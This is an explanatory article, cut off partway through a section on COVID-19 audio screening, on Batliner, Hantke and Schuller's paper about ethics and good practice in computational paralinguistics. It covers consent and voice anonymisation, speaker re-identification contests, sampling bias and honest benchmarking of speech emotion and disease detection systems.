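# Batliner, Hantke and Schuller on ethics and good practice in computational paralinguistics

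## The paper, its field and its argument that good research is part of ethics

Computational paralinguistics uses computers to find out how something was said or written, and by what kind of person, rather than what was said. Researchers build programs that estimate from a recording whether a caller is angry, how old a speaker is, or whether a patient's speech shows signs of disease. In *Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics*, Anton Batliner, Simone Hantke and Björn Schuller set out rules for this work. They thought discussion of ethics was too often limited to privacy. Their rules also cover the quality of the research, in how a team chooses its speakers, tests its system and reports the result.

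Batliner, a phonetician by training, worked at the University of Augsburg and at the Pattern Recognition Lab in Erlangen. Schuller, an electrical engineer, was a professor at Augsburg and at Imperial College London. Hantke had finished a doctorate in Munich in 2018, partly on ways of collecting speech data, and worked at audEERING, an audio analysis company where Schuller was also an officer. The three released their manuscript through Augsburg's repository on 24 September 2020. It came out online that year in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, which Schuller had previously edited, and then appeared in the July to September 2022 issue.

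*Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics* has had a modest reach, as far as citations measure it. The Technical University of Munich's research portal showed 19 Scopus citations for it on 25 June 2026. Two weeks earlier, Schuller (2026) reported 86,129 citations for all his publications. That figure comes from Google Scholar, which gives higher counts than Scopus, but the choice of database cannot explain such a large gap.

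### What belongs to the field

Two questions mark the border of the field. Does the signal come from the voice? Does it consist of words? Batliner and colleagues include everything for which at least one answer is yes:

| | Words | No words |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice** | Intonation and voice quality carried on speech | Laughter, grunts, filled pauses such as "um" |
| **No voice** | Written text | Faces, posture, gait: outside the field |

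The field covers anything a person produces that a microphone can record or text can represent. Word choice counts in both speech and writing, because "lady" and "woman" may refer to the same person but convey different attitudes. The authors define the field by what researchers want to find out, not by the technique they use, so it includes sentiment analysis of written film reviews even though nobody speaks.

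Researchers look for either short-lived speaker states (such as anger) or long-lasting speaker traits (such as age). Some conditions, such as intoxication, lie between the two. The difference matters ethically because an angry caller calms down, whereas a regional accent stays with a person and marks them as a member of a group that others may look down on.

Affective computing, the study of machines that recognise or simulate emotion, overlaps with computational paralinguistics when a computer infers emotion from voice or text. It also covers facial expressions, bodily signals and robots that display feelings, while computational paralinguistics extends to subjects other than emotion, such as accent, age and speech disorders.

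### Why the authors thought the field needed ethics

For decades phoneticians, linguists and speech engineers hardly had to think about ethics. Participants gave their consent informally, and universities and funding bodies did not formally ask for more. Medicine and psychology had long worked under stricter rules. The psychologist Roddy Cowie observed that people in affective computing mostly trained in engineering and mathematics, without courses on ethics, and that finding ethical issues at the heart of their discipline "can come as a shock". Batliner and colleagues extend his remark to all of speech and language processing. They add that a university without a medical department might still have no ethics committee, and that committees elsewhere adapted their rules to each new proposal more or less ad hoc.

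Meanwhile, speech technology had expanded beyond what a person said. A dictation program returns the words a speaker chose, but a program that detects sleepiness or drunkenness in the same recording returns something the speaker may not have meant to disclose.

The field had also moved from research towards applications, whose results somebody uses to accept or reject a person, whereas a laboratory study reports performance for a group of speakers. In 2014 Batliner and Schuller could still describe the field as mostly research, but by 2020 Batliner, Hantke and Schuller reported that personnel departments in large companies were already using voice and language cues to test personality.

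The move from small to big data is less complete. A typical small study has 10 to 50 participants, often students who earn course credit, and the researchers must conceal their identities. A big-data study takes several hundred or several thousand speakers from a source such as YouTube. The researchers never meet these speakers, and the danger is that somebody later identifies them. The authors concede that most work in the field still uses small data, because the phenomena are vague and experts often have to label each recording by hand. This part of their case for new rules therefore rests partly on a forecast that big data will become more common.

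They list further changes that make the ethical questions more serious. Researchers had turned from ordinary speakers to unusual ones, such as children with autism, who are easier to identify because they belong to small groups. They had begun to combine voice with video, in which people are easier to recognize than in sound alone. They also wanted systems that did more than attach a label, for instance by showing which feature of a voice departs from the norm.

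The neighbouring field of affective computing has since made ethics a routine part of publishing. According to Blueskeye's *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a company blog post, the journal's editors had discussed in 2019 whether authors should have to declare approval by an ethics board, but dropped the idea for fear of shutting out researchers in places without strict ethical frameworks. The field's main conference went further, and *Ethical Risks, Concerns, and Practices of Affective Computing* (2023) analyses the ethical impact statements in 70 papers accepted there. The Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), in *ACII 2025*, allowed authors an extra page for such a statement at the 2025 meeting, where Schuller was one of the general chairs. The 2020 article was right about the direction of this change, though none of this shows that it caused it.

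### Four principles from medicine

Batliner and colleagues use principlism (which they spell "principalism") as their moral framework. This approach from medical ethics is built on four principles. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm. Autonomy requires respect for a person's decisions, even those against their own interest. Justice is harder to define. In medicine it concerns fair access to care, and in discussions of artificial intelligence it also covers bias and discrimination.

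Suppose a hospital offers a telephone test that screens voices for a disease. Beneficence is a reason to offer the test if it finds illness early. Non-maleficence is a reason to consider the healthy people it would alarm. Autonomy means that a patient may refuse the test, however useful it might be, and justice is a concern if the test works badly for people with a strong dialect.

The authors introduce the main moral theories, which judge an act by duty, by consequences or by the character of the person acting, but do not derive these principles from any single one. They observe that applied ethics often falls back on common sense. They also do not believe that a fixed set of rules would be enough, since nobody can foresee exactly how people will use a technology. Researchers therefore have to estimate which outcomes are likely and whether they would be good or bad.

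A list of principles does not settle conflicts between them. Screening a whole population, for example, might benefit society but override an individual's will. The authors accept this limitation and hold that all four principles apply to every use, with only their weight varying. They advise researchers to look hardest at possible harm, because everyone who builds an application claims that it does good.

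Batliner and colleagues place privacy under autonomy, whereas Luciano Floridi and colleagues, in a 2018 framework for artificial intelligence, had placed it under non-maleficence. Treating privacy as a matter of autonomy means that a speaker's refusal counts even when no harm would follow. If privacy mattered only as protection from harm, a researcher who could show that a recording was harmless would have little left to answer for.

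### Conduct inside science and effects outside it

The authors also separate microethics from macroethics, terms they take from the engineering ethicist Joseph Herkert. Microethics concerns conduct within science, so a researcher who copies a colleague's work violates it. Macroethics concerns the effects of science on individuals, groups and society, and includes the question of whether anyone should build a system that guesses sexual orientation from a voice.

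Herkert's microethics dealt with individuals and relations inside the engineering profession. Batliner and colleagues extend it to the soundness of the science, an addition that goes back to the 2014 conference paper their article expands. That paper, Batliner and Schuller's *More Than Fifty Years of Speech and Language Processing*, distinguished "intrinsic" ethics, which aims at sound scientific results, from "extrinsic" ethics, which concerns what society requires of those results. It treated the reporting of results as belonging to both. A performance figure is a scientific finding, but it also shapes what the public expects and what a buyer will do with a system.

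The 2014 paper has five questions for researchers to ask in the course of a study:

1. Is it acceptable to address this research question at all?
2. How can researchers secure the consent and privacy of the people whose speech they use, including people who do not know that their data are in a study?
3. How should researchers encode the data so that privacy lasts into the future?
4. How should they design possible applications to meet ethical demands?
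5. How can they communicate results without raising unrealistic expectations?

Batliner and Schuller assign the first and last questions to society, the two privacy questions to the individual, and the question about applications to both.

### Good science as an ethical duty

In their 2020 article, Batliner, Hantke and Schuller mainly argue that good research is easier to defend ethically than bad research. They take the idea from earlier writers on research ethics, including the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Peter Blanck, and apply it to speech. One reason they give is that bad studies waste money, most of it public. They also cite durability, and suggest that if an article is still worth reading after a generation, its authors most likely followed good practice.

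Another reason, which recurs in their examples, is that people act on research results, so an unsound result can harm someone who never took part in the study. The authors call the performance that companies claim for voice-based personality tests "more than doubtful". If such a test wrongly screens out an applicant, bad measurement has harmed that person, however well the company protected the recording. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it shows how a technical fault can injure a particular person. The appeal to durability is weaker, because evidence of whether research lasts arrives a generation too late to guide anyone. The authors also admit that "good practice" is a fuzzy concept.

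They also limit the claim by noting that research can protect privacy and still be bad. A team may get signed consent from every participant and encrypt every file, but test its system on too few speakers to learn anything. The participants would then have given their time and recordings for nothing. Ethics committees mostly look at consent and privacy, so such a study could easily pass review.

Sound science can also serve a bad end. The authors give the example of a dictatorship that uses speaker identification to prosecute its opponents, where an accurate system does more damage than a faulty one. They also say that health screening by insurers or employers can be unethical even when the diagnosis is correct. Good research is therefore only part of ethics. The authors add that a system that performs somewhat worse may be the better choice if people can understand its results or if it avoids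 stigmatising a group, so they do not equate good research with the highest score.

The idea that research quality belongs under ethics now appears in ordinary papers. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) is based wholly on simulations, with no participants or personal data. Under the older understanding of ethics, there was almost nothing to declare. Its ethical impact statement nevertheless includes a passage on research integrity that cites reproducible conditions and openly available code.

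### The rules in order

Batliner and colleagues arrange their rules as a flowchart that follows the course of a study:

1. **Prerequisites.** Be honest: give a full account of where the data came from, do not plagiarise, and do not sign work to which you contributed nothing of substance.
2. **Representativity.** Choose a sample that stands for the people and the phenomenon that the system is meant to cover.
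3. **Points of reference.** Use shared datasets, data splits, methods or measures, so that others can compare a new approach with existing ones.
4. **Aim.** Settle whether the system will make an immediate decision about one person (a single instance decision) or serve for monitoring or screening that people assess later.
5. **Interpretability.** Make it possible to explain the system's results in terms a human understands.
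6. **Measures.** Report performance in figures that are correct and that people outside the field can follow.

Two concerns apply to all six steps. The authors tie the first, privacy, to autonomy, and the second, balancing the interests of individuals, groups and society, to the remaining three principles. Among the steps themselves, they relate representativity, points of reference and the choice of aim to justice, and the last two steps to autonomy, since patients cannot make an informed decision about a result they do not understand.

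This chart has no box for the 2014 question of whether to take up a topic at all. The question remains only as part of the balancing of interests at the side, so a team could work through the six steps in order without asking it. Where the chart places the aim is also debatable, because researchers can hardly judge whether a sample is representative before they know what the system is for.

The following sections group the steps slightly differently. The section on collecting speech covers representativity along with consent and privacy. The section on testing covers points of reference and measures, and the section on decisions about people covers the aim and interpretability.

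## Collecting speech: consent, privacy and whose voices are recorded

Before recording anyone, a research team has to decide what it will tell the speakers, how it will store their voices and who else may hear them. Batliner and colleagues take their checklist from Stacey and Stacey, who in 2012 listed eight principles common to codes of research ethics:

1. Obtain informed consent, which rules out secret observation.
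2. Keep participants' identities and information confidential.
3. Avoid harm, including psychological harm, and do good.
4. Take account of vulnerable groups.
5. Let participants withdraw.
6. Restrict the use of the data.
7. Store the data with care.
8. Avoid conflicts of interest.

A team that wants to record 30 people with depression talking about their week has to tell them that a program will search their voices for signs of illness, and whether other laboratories will receive copies of the recordings. The team needs a plan for a participant who becomes distressed, and a way to delete the recordings of anyone who drops out. If a company that sells a voice test for depression offers to pay for the study, the team has to deal with a conflict of interest.

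Batliner and colleagues call the list fairly complete but think its items matter more in some disciplines than in others. Unlike a new drug, which can injure a patient at once, a speech recording normally harms nobody unless researchers use intrusive methods to put participants into a certain mood. The main danger is that somebody later links the recording to the speaker.

This view makes Batliner, Hantke and Schuller sympathetic to critics of medical-style ethics review. They cite Schrag, who accused review boards of "ethical imperialism" towards the social sciences, and Plattner, who wrote that ethnographic research could harm participants but was very unlikely to. The comparison with ethnography works well for the recording session but less well for later uses of the recordings, because a speech database may be shared with many laboratories and used to train systems that assess other people.

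### Old recordings and speech from the web

Ethics review came late to the field, so laboratories hold older databases that never had full clearance. Batliner and colleagues found that what to do with them had been little explored. They ask whether privacy requirements might expire, as copyright does, so that old recordings become oral history that researchers can study without the speakers' consent. They think it virtually impossible to identify an adult from speech recorded 20 years earlier in childhood. They suggest that if identification becomes possible only after several decades, researchers might reasonably treat the recordings as history by then.

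That suggestion depends on predicting what machines will be able to do. It also leaves out what the child said, which may include a surname or an account of a family quarrel. It gives no number of years either, so a laboratory with tapes from 1995 still does not know whether it may use them.

Speech from the web is a more pressing case, because people who post a video on YouTube do not expect to become research subjects. Batliner and colleagues observe that in any other kind of research the lack of consent would be a major breach of ethics, yet the field seems to tolerate it as long as researchers do not publish the data. They describe this custom without defending it. Keeping the data private protects the speakers' identities, but the speakers still have not consented, and they cannot withdraw from a study they do not know about.

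### Two ways to anonymise speech

Removing speakers' names is not enough to hide who they are, whether a team recruits them or collects their speech from the web. Batliner and colleagues point to Narayanan and Shmatikov, who in 2008 re-identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings.

A speaker's age, gender and accent are harder to remove from a dataset than a name, because a dataset without any trace of them would have little left to study. These attributes also narrow down who the speaker could be. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) examines an attack that uses them this way. Classifiers estimate four attributes of an unknown speaker, and the attacker then looks for a known speaker with exactly the same profile.

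Batliner and colleagues describe two strategies for anonymising speech. One transforms the whole recording. A team can shift its frequencies, encrypt it, or release only numbers computed from it, such as the highest pitch. They cite a study of depressed speakers in which frequency shifting hid identities fairly well and made depression only slightly harder to detect. They still conclude that such methods may suit particular applications but not serious research, which needs the raw recordings.

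The other strategy masks particular words. A beep covers a name or a profession in the audio, and a dummy word replaces it in the transcript. Everything else remains available for research, including the speaker's personal style, which can still identify them. The beep also removes the pitch and timing of the words it covers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) add in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* that an attacker may infer sensitive facts from the surrounding words, and that background noise such as a station announcement can reveal where somebody was.

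Their article reports on a contest that measures the drawbacks of the first strategy. In the VoicePrivacy Challenges, held since 2020, teams build programs that disguise a voice, and an automatic attacker tries to recognise the speaker anyway. The attacker has other recordings of each speaker and a copy of the disguising program. It compares two recordings to decide whether the same person is talking. The organisers report its equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The EER is 0% for an attacker that makes no errors and 50% for one that guesses.

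In the 2024 contest, the attacker's error rate on undisguised speech was 4.6%. The most protective system raised it to 49.5% by converting the speech to text and having a synthetic voice read the text aloud. This preserved most of the words, and a speech recogniser got 3.75% of them wrong, compared with 1.85% in the originals. However, most of the emotion was lost. A program that sorted recordings into four emotions recognised on average 71% of the examples of each emotion in the originals, but only 30.6% after anonymisation, when guessing would give 25%. It recognised almost no sadness in the anonymised speech.

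Other systems offered a compromise, including one that raised the attacker's error rate to 34.5% and kept the emotion score at 61%. Among the systems that followed the rules and pushed the error rate above 40%, the best emotion score was 47%. These results support the authors' doubts about using altered recordings for research, at least on emotion. A linguist who needs only the words would lose much less.

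### How much a recording gives away

Batliner and colleagues sort speech data by how much personal information they contain, on four scales that run from less to more. Two recordings show how the typology works:

| | Ordinary adult reading a set text | Patient talking freely on video |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of speech** | Less: read aloud | More: spontaneous, possibly about private matters |
| **Speaker** | Less: typical adult | More: member of a small group with a speech disorder |
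| **Medium** | Medium: sound only | More: face and body as well |
| **Further information** | Less: pronunciation only | More: state of health, age, weight |

Batliner, Hantke and Schuller call recordings like the first "most anonymous", as long as researchers keep the speaker's name and other details confidential. They think speakers are more likely to be identified the closer a recording is to the patient's end of the scales. An ethics committee can use the scales to ask for stricter protection where it is most needed.

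The VoicePrivacy results show that even recordings close to the "most anonymous" type in the typology can identify the speaker. The contest uses clean English audiobook readings, and the attacker recognised most speakers whose voices were not disguised. Tomashenko and colleagues list the absence of children's speech and disordered speech among the limits of their data, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods for disguising voices would protect patients.

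Batliner, Hantke and Schuller support their relaxed view of speech with several factual claims, the first of which concerns the "voice print". They reject as "utopic" the belief that a voice identifies a person as a fingerprint does, though they accept that recognition is easier when there are few candidates. The error rate on undisguised speech supports their position. With a false match rate of 4.6%, a search through a city of a million people would wrongly flag about 46,000. Stronger recognisers make fewer errors, but a court would need far greater accuracy.

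An attacker needs much less certainty than a court, and attackers have improved. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to break seven of the anonymisation systems from the 2024 contest. The best attacks cut the attackers' error rate by 25 to 44% of its earlier value, and the organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection. The best anonymisers still kept the error rate above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. The 2026 contest uses an even stronger attacker, so *LiveAnon* (2026), on disguising live speech, reports its results for the two contests separately.

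Average error rates can also hide the risk to particular people. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, tested 4,949 speakers individually. Their attacker matched disguised speech to the most similar voice in a pool of between 21 and 22,024 known speakers. For most speakers, the attacker almost always failed when given a single utterance but succeeded on every attempt when given five.

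The test favoured the attacker in one respect, since the right person was always in the pool. Its results still undermine any promise that a disguised recording is safe, because few participants in a speech study say only one sentence. Dufour and colleagues also found only five speakers who were easy to identify under all 18 combinations of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech, but 87% were easy to identify under at least one. A team therefore cannot screen out a few vulnerable voices and release the rest. *Beyond EER* (2026) applied five measures of identity leakage to anonymisation systems and found that the verdict on privacy could depend on the measure used.

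The claim that speech identifies people less than video is partly true by definition, since a video with sound contains the voice and adds a face. The VoicePrivacy contests use only sound, so they cannot test whether a voice alone identifies someone less reliably than a face alone.

Doxing means publishing somebody's personal information online, often to humiliate or threaten them. In 2020 Batliner and colleagues wrote that they had "not seen (yet!)" a case based on speech alone. They thought speech from a scientific database was an unlikely source because misusing it would take too many steps. The later experiments measure what an attacker could do in a laboratory, so they do not show that such doxing has happened. They do weaken the argument that misuse would take too many steps, since the team behind most of the best attacks in 2025 simply adapted an existing speaker recogniser.

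Batliner, Hantke and Schuller were more worried about forgery. They wrote that imitating a particular person's voice seemed "on the verge" of becoming technically possible and publicly available, and that one day anybody might be imitated almost perfectly. The technology has since become routine in anonymisation. Most systems in the 2024 contest used voice conversion, and several gave the speaker the voice of another real person from a database. *LiveAnon* needs only three seconds of that other person's speech. These systems are meant to hide the original speaker, and the contests do not measure whether a listener would mistake the result for the other person. The typology has no scale for the risk of forgery. A clean recording of an ordinary adult reading aloud, which it ranks as safest, may be good material for a forger.

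### The dilemma of sharing

A few decades ago speech researchers seldom exchanged recordings, partly because the data were on tape and partly because researchers regarded the data as their own property. Batliner and colleagues welcome the change to open data because taxpayers fund much of the research and nobody can check a claim without the recordings behind it. Small companies in the field mostly release neither data nor algorithms, so outsiders can criticise a supposed lie detector only on general grounds. Batliner and colleagues see open challenges with shared data as the only possible countermeasure. Schuller and Batliner have a stake in this, having helped to run a series of such challenges since 2009.

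Batliner, Hantke and Schuller also accept that privacy becomes easier to violate as more people get access to the data. "This dilemma cannot be solved but only balanced," they write. A researcher who wanted to be completely safe would have to stop collecting and publishing data, which would leave the field to "less serious players". They would rather weigh, in each case, what it would take to identify a speaker, what somebody could gain by it, and what good the research might do.

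The VoicePrivacy contests are good evidence for openness. The organisers gave outside teams the disguised recordings and descriptions of the systems, which allowed the teams to discover that the anonymisers were weaker than they had seemed. If the developers had kept this material to themselves, speakers might have continued to trust protection that did not work.

The same episode also provides the strongest reply. A team that released disguised recordings in 2024 would have judged the risk by that year's attackers, and the judgement was out of date a year later. Because nobody can recall the copies, a participant can no longer withdraw in any useful sense, although the fifth of the eight principles allows it. The people who weigh the risks against the benefits also gain publications from the data, while the speakers bear the risks. Batliner and colleagues themselves base privacy on autonomy,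 so benefits that outweigh the risks cannot replace a speaker's agreement.

This reply does not rule out sharing, but it means a team should ask for consent to release separately from consent to record and tell speakers plainly that release is permanent. Balancing is much harder to defend for speech taken from the web without consent.

Batliner and Schuller returned to the problem with Neumann and other colleagues in *Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics* (2023). They describe a compromise in which a system learns on the speaker's own device and sends back only adjustments to the model, not the recording. This protects the speaker better but leaves sceptical outsiders with no recordings to check. They also observe that academic licences often forbid commercial use to prevent abuse, which also prevents anyone from comparing commercial systems with academic ones.

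### Whose voices, and what they stand for

A team can settle consent and privacy and still record the wrong people. Batliner and colleagues' rule of representativity covers both the population the system will be used on and the phenomenon it should detect.

Batliner, Hantke and Schuller say that small samples never represent a population and that large ones mostly represent Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Large samples also become outdated. In an example they quote from text processing, many tools for English and German were trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that were more than 20 years old. The newspapers' average readers were 55 and 47.

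A system can work badly for a minority even when its sample of speakers mirrors the population. If 50 of 1,000 speakers have a strong regional accent, as in the population, a system that fails on all 50 can still be right for 95% of speakers. Batliner, Neumann and colleagues therefore allow researchers to skew a sample on purpose, for instance by adding speakers with the accent. They also distinguish between describing people and making decisions about them. Reproducing existing inequalities may be harmless in a description, but a system that learns from past hiring and then ranks applicants will perpetuate those inequalities.

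The phenomenon is difficult to represent because researchers can seldom observe it directly and have to measure a proxy instead. The proxy for non-native speech is very direct, since speech is non-native when it sounds non-native. Using an accent to predict whether somebody will repay a loan is less direct, because it takes two uncertain guesses, from accent to neighbourhood and from neighbourhood to repayment. The same measurement can also be more direct for one purpose than for another. Heart rate, for example, is exactly what a heart-rate monitor should measure, but it is only an indication of stress.

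If a team records patients in a clinic and healthy people at home, its system may learn to distinguish the two locations and only appear to detect the disease. Batliner, Neumann and colleagues call mistaken proxies like this pseudo-proxies. They use the term partial proxy for evidence such as a speaker's own rating of their mood, which researchers cannot avoid using but should not mistake for the mood itself.

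A vocal cue that detects conflict well in one culture may fail in another. Batliner and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Grèzes, Richards and Rosenberg in which a single feature, how much speakers talked over each other, beat a standard system with 6,373 features by three percentage points at detecting conflict in conversations. But overlap signals interest in what Batliner and colleagues call the "Latin" style of conversation, and people in some Asian cultures generally avoid it as impolite. A conflict detector built on overlap could mistake a friendly conversation in one country for a quarrel and miss a real quarrel in another. Batliner and colleagues take these contrasts from books on intercultural communication and do not report a test of the detector elsewhere, so the failure is a plausible prediction. The broad cultural labels also call for caution, since people within one country differ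 in how they converse.

### Bias in the world and bias in the system

Batliner and colleagues discuss a system that decides which prisoners may have a day's leave. If black people appear more often among repeat offenders in the statistics, the system will refuse them leave more often. Critics then call the algorithm racist. Batliner and colleagues answer that the algorithm only reproduces a bias that exists in the world, and that scientists and society must counteract it.

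Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, had already explained why this is incomplete. Besides the bias that exists in the data beforehand, they describe four technical biases that designers introduce themselves. Batliner, Neumann and colleagues adopt all four. A system for detecting angry callers shows where each comes in:

| Technical bias | The choice behind it | Example |
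|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | How to turn behaviour into data | Listeners rate anger from 1 to 5, but the team stores only "angry" or "not angry" |
| **Modelling** | Which features and type of model to use | The system treats loudness as anger and misjudges callers who are hard of hearing |
| **Label** | What counts as the right answer | The labels show what listeners took for anger, which may differ from what callers felt |
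| **Optimisation** | Which errors to reduce | The team wants to miss few angry callers, so the system flags more calm ones |

The callers did not cause any of these errors. The prison example has the same problem. Dobbe and colleagues point out that crime prediction often relies on arrest records, which may not match who committed crimes. A system trained on these records reflects whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

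They also describe emergent bias, which arises once people use a system. For example, an algorithm meant to reflect where crime happens can change where arrests are made. If it uses arrest records to direct police patrols, officers will make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already watch, and the new records will lead it to send them back there, whatever the true crime rate.

The 2020 claim is therefore too generous to designers. It also fits poorly with the authors' own warnings about proxies, which concern choices that researchers make. *Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics*, which Batliner and Schuller co-wrote, later states more strongly that technical biases "cannot be avoided" and that researchers have to take care of them. Recording a wider range of voices helps make the data representative, but it would not restore the anger ratings that a team had thrown away or change which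 errors it had decided to tolerate.

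## Testing a system and reporting the result honestly

A team trains a system on some of its recordings and tests it on the others. A high score may mean that the method is good, or only that the recordings were easy. If both the method and the data are new, nobody can tell which. Batliner and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test a new method on data that others have already used, and to test a new dataset with a known method.

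They call such shared elements points of reference. One of their examples combines a public dataset, a reproducible split into training and test recordings, a support vector machine (SVM) and a simple performance measure. An SVM, an older type of classifier, looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Researchers know roughly what to expect from it, so an unusually high score on new data suggests that the data are easy to classify.

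Datasets for the same task can differ considerably in difficulty. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) compares systems on two Spanish-language datasets by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy speaker. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results were on average 0.15 higher on one dataset than on the other. A team that used only the easier dataset might have credited its method for the higher scores.

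Batliner and colleagues also ask for tests on unseen speakers and on unseen material, such as sentences that do not occur in the training data. In *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026), a system that detected flare-ups of lung disease reached an AUC of 0.89 when the same patients appeared in the training and test recordings, but 0.62 when the patients were different. The system had partly learned to recognise the patients.

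Batliner, Hantke and Schuller recommend unweighted average recall (UAR) as a performance measure. Suppose a test set has 900 healthy speakers and 100 ill ones. A program that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 90%. Its recall is 100% for the healthy and 0% for the ill, so its UAR is the average of the two, 50%, the same as guessing. With five classes, guessing gives 20%. UAR counts a rare class as much as a common one, which Batliner and colleagues also value for ethical reasons, because the rare class is often a minority.

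### Fifteen years of emotion recognition

Batliner and Schuller later applied this rule to their own field. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 audio models on two datasets. The models ranged from small neural networks that used hand-designed features to large networks already trained on huge collections of speech.

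The older dataset, FAU-AIBO, contains 18,216 short stretches of speech from German children talking to a machine that a person secretly controlled. It was the basis of a public contest in 2009, so its old results serve as points of reference. The newer one, MSP-Podcast, has about 77,000 clips from podcasts. The table gives the UAR on each task:

| | FAU-AIBO, 2 classes | FAU-AIBO, 5 classes | MSP-Podcast, 4 classes |
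|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| **2009 baseline** | 67.7% | 38.2% | – |
| **2009 winners** | 70.3% | 41.7% | – |
| **Best 2009 entries combined** | 71.2% | 44.0% | – |
| **Best of the 43 models, fixed settings** | 69.2% | 42.8% | 60.9% |
| **Best model after tuning** | 71.7% | 45.4% | 65.0% |

On the children's speech, the best tuned models beat the combined entries of 2009 by only 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. The comparison also favoured the new models, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately chose the settings that did best on the test data. They tried 18 combinations for each of five models, whereas each contestant in 2009 had 25 attempts in all.

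Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe a plateau since the arrival of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Across the 43 models, the year of publication had almost no correlation with UAR. Several recent models did no better than guessing, probably because the fixed settings did not suit them, which weakens the finding. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call their answer on progress inconclusive. They also left out models that join an audio system to a large language model, so the plateau may not extend to those.

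The results bear indirectly on a remark in the 2020 article. Batliner and colleagues suggested that SVMs might not be much worse than deep networks as long as labelled data remained scarce. None of the 43 models is an SVM, so the closest comparison is with small networks that use similar hand-designed features. On the children's speech, one with features from 2010 reached 68.9% and 40.6% under the fixed settings, close to the best model. On the larger podcast dataset, the best network of this kind reached 50.5%, while the two best transformers reached 57.0% and 60.9%. (The higher score belongs to a model that had already trained on an earlier release of the same podcasts.)

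The remark therefore looks reasonable for small datasets but too favourable to older methods for large ones, although the two datasets also differ in language and speaker age. Networks that first learn from unlabelled speech also need fewer labelled examples, so a shortage of labelled data is a weaker reason to use SVMs than it was in 2020.

### When everyone uses the same dataset

According to Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, most researchers quietly abandoned FAU-AIBO as a point of reference and moved to datasets that were often smaller and less natural. The most cited of these is IEMOCAP, in which actors perform scripted and improvised scenes.

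*Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition and compared the purposes researchers gave with the data they used. IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted speech, appeared in 41% of the papers, and in almost 60% of those from 2016 to 2024. Researchers used it for every kind of purpose in the survey, from voice assistants to screening emergency calls. Of the 16 papers that gave healthcare as a purpose, 11 reported tests almost entirely on acted speech. Another 16 papers used IEMOCAP alone, but only two mentioned entertainment, the purpose acted speech suits best.

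Acted emotion can be much easier to recognise. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested their best podcast model on EmoDB, a set of acted German recordings, its UAR rose from 60.9% to 80.6%, although it had never trained on that dataset. A clinic that relied on the higher figure would overestimate how well the system works with real patients.

Wong and colleagues suggest that standardisation may explain the popularity of a few datasets, because a result on a familiar benchmark is easier to compare with earlier work and so easier to publish. The rule of comparability then conflicts with the rule of representativity. A team that wants to detect distress in helpline calls should record such calls, but it will have no other results to compare with its own. If it uses IEMOCAP, it can compare its score with dozens of others, but none of them is good evidence of how well a system would work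 on helpline calls. In the survey, data that a team had collected for its own study became much rarer after 2015.

The 2020 rules allow a team to test its new method on a standard dataset to judge the method, and then compare it with a known method on helpline calls to judge the application. Running both tests takes more time and money than running one, and reviewers may ask only for the first. IEMOCAP is also a poor standard because it has no agreed test split. Some researchers hold out one speaker at a time and others a whole session, so two scores on the same recordings may not be comparable.

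### The Closed World Fallacy

A system can do well on suitable data, with a proper split, and still fail on kinds of people that the test left out. Researchers commit what Batliner and colleagues call the Closed World Fallacy when they assume that performance on a few controlled classes will carry over to a world with many other classes.

Their example is Parkinson's disease. An experiment typically compares patients with healthy people of similar age who speak the same language. If doctors use the system to follow patients whose diagnosis they already know, the experiment is a fair guide to how well it will work. It is a less reliable guide for screening the public, because some of those tested will have depression, Alzheimer's disease or another speech disorder. These conditions can affect speech in similar ways, and a system trained only to distinguish "Parkinson's" from "healthy" has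 no correct label for them.

Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, tested almost exactly this case. They trained classifiers on Spanish, German and Czech recordings of people with Parkinson's and healthy speakers, then applied the classifiers to another German group of 18 Parkinson's patients, 36 people with dementia and matched healthy speakers. Of 540 combinations of features, training data and speech tasks, only nine separated the Parkinson's patients from healthy speakers even moderately well, and none of those nine distinguished Parkinson's from dementia. Because there were so few patients, Kopar and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a signal specific to Parkinson's, not that none exists.

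In their earlier tests, which added no new disease, average UAR fell by 12.5 percentage points when the recording conditions changed and by 16.3 points when the classifiers moved to a dataset in another language. In *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025), accuracy fell from 79.6% on the original dataset to 51.1% on another. Batliner and colleagues define the fallacy by missing classes, but a laboratory's data is also limited to its own rooms and microphones.

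### COVID-19 and the problem of confounding

During the pandemic, many researchers hoped to detect COVID-19 from a cough or a spoken sentence. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2023), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, including Schuller, counted 93 papers that had reported promising results by July 2022. They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England between March 2021 and March 2022, of whom 23,514 had tested positive in a laboratory.

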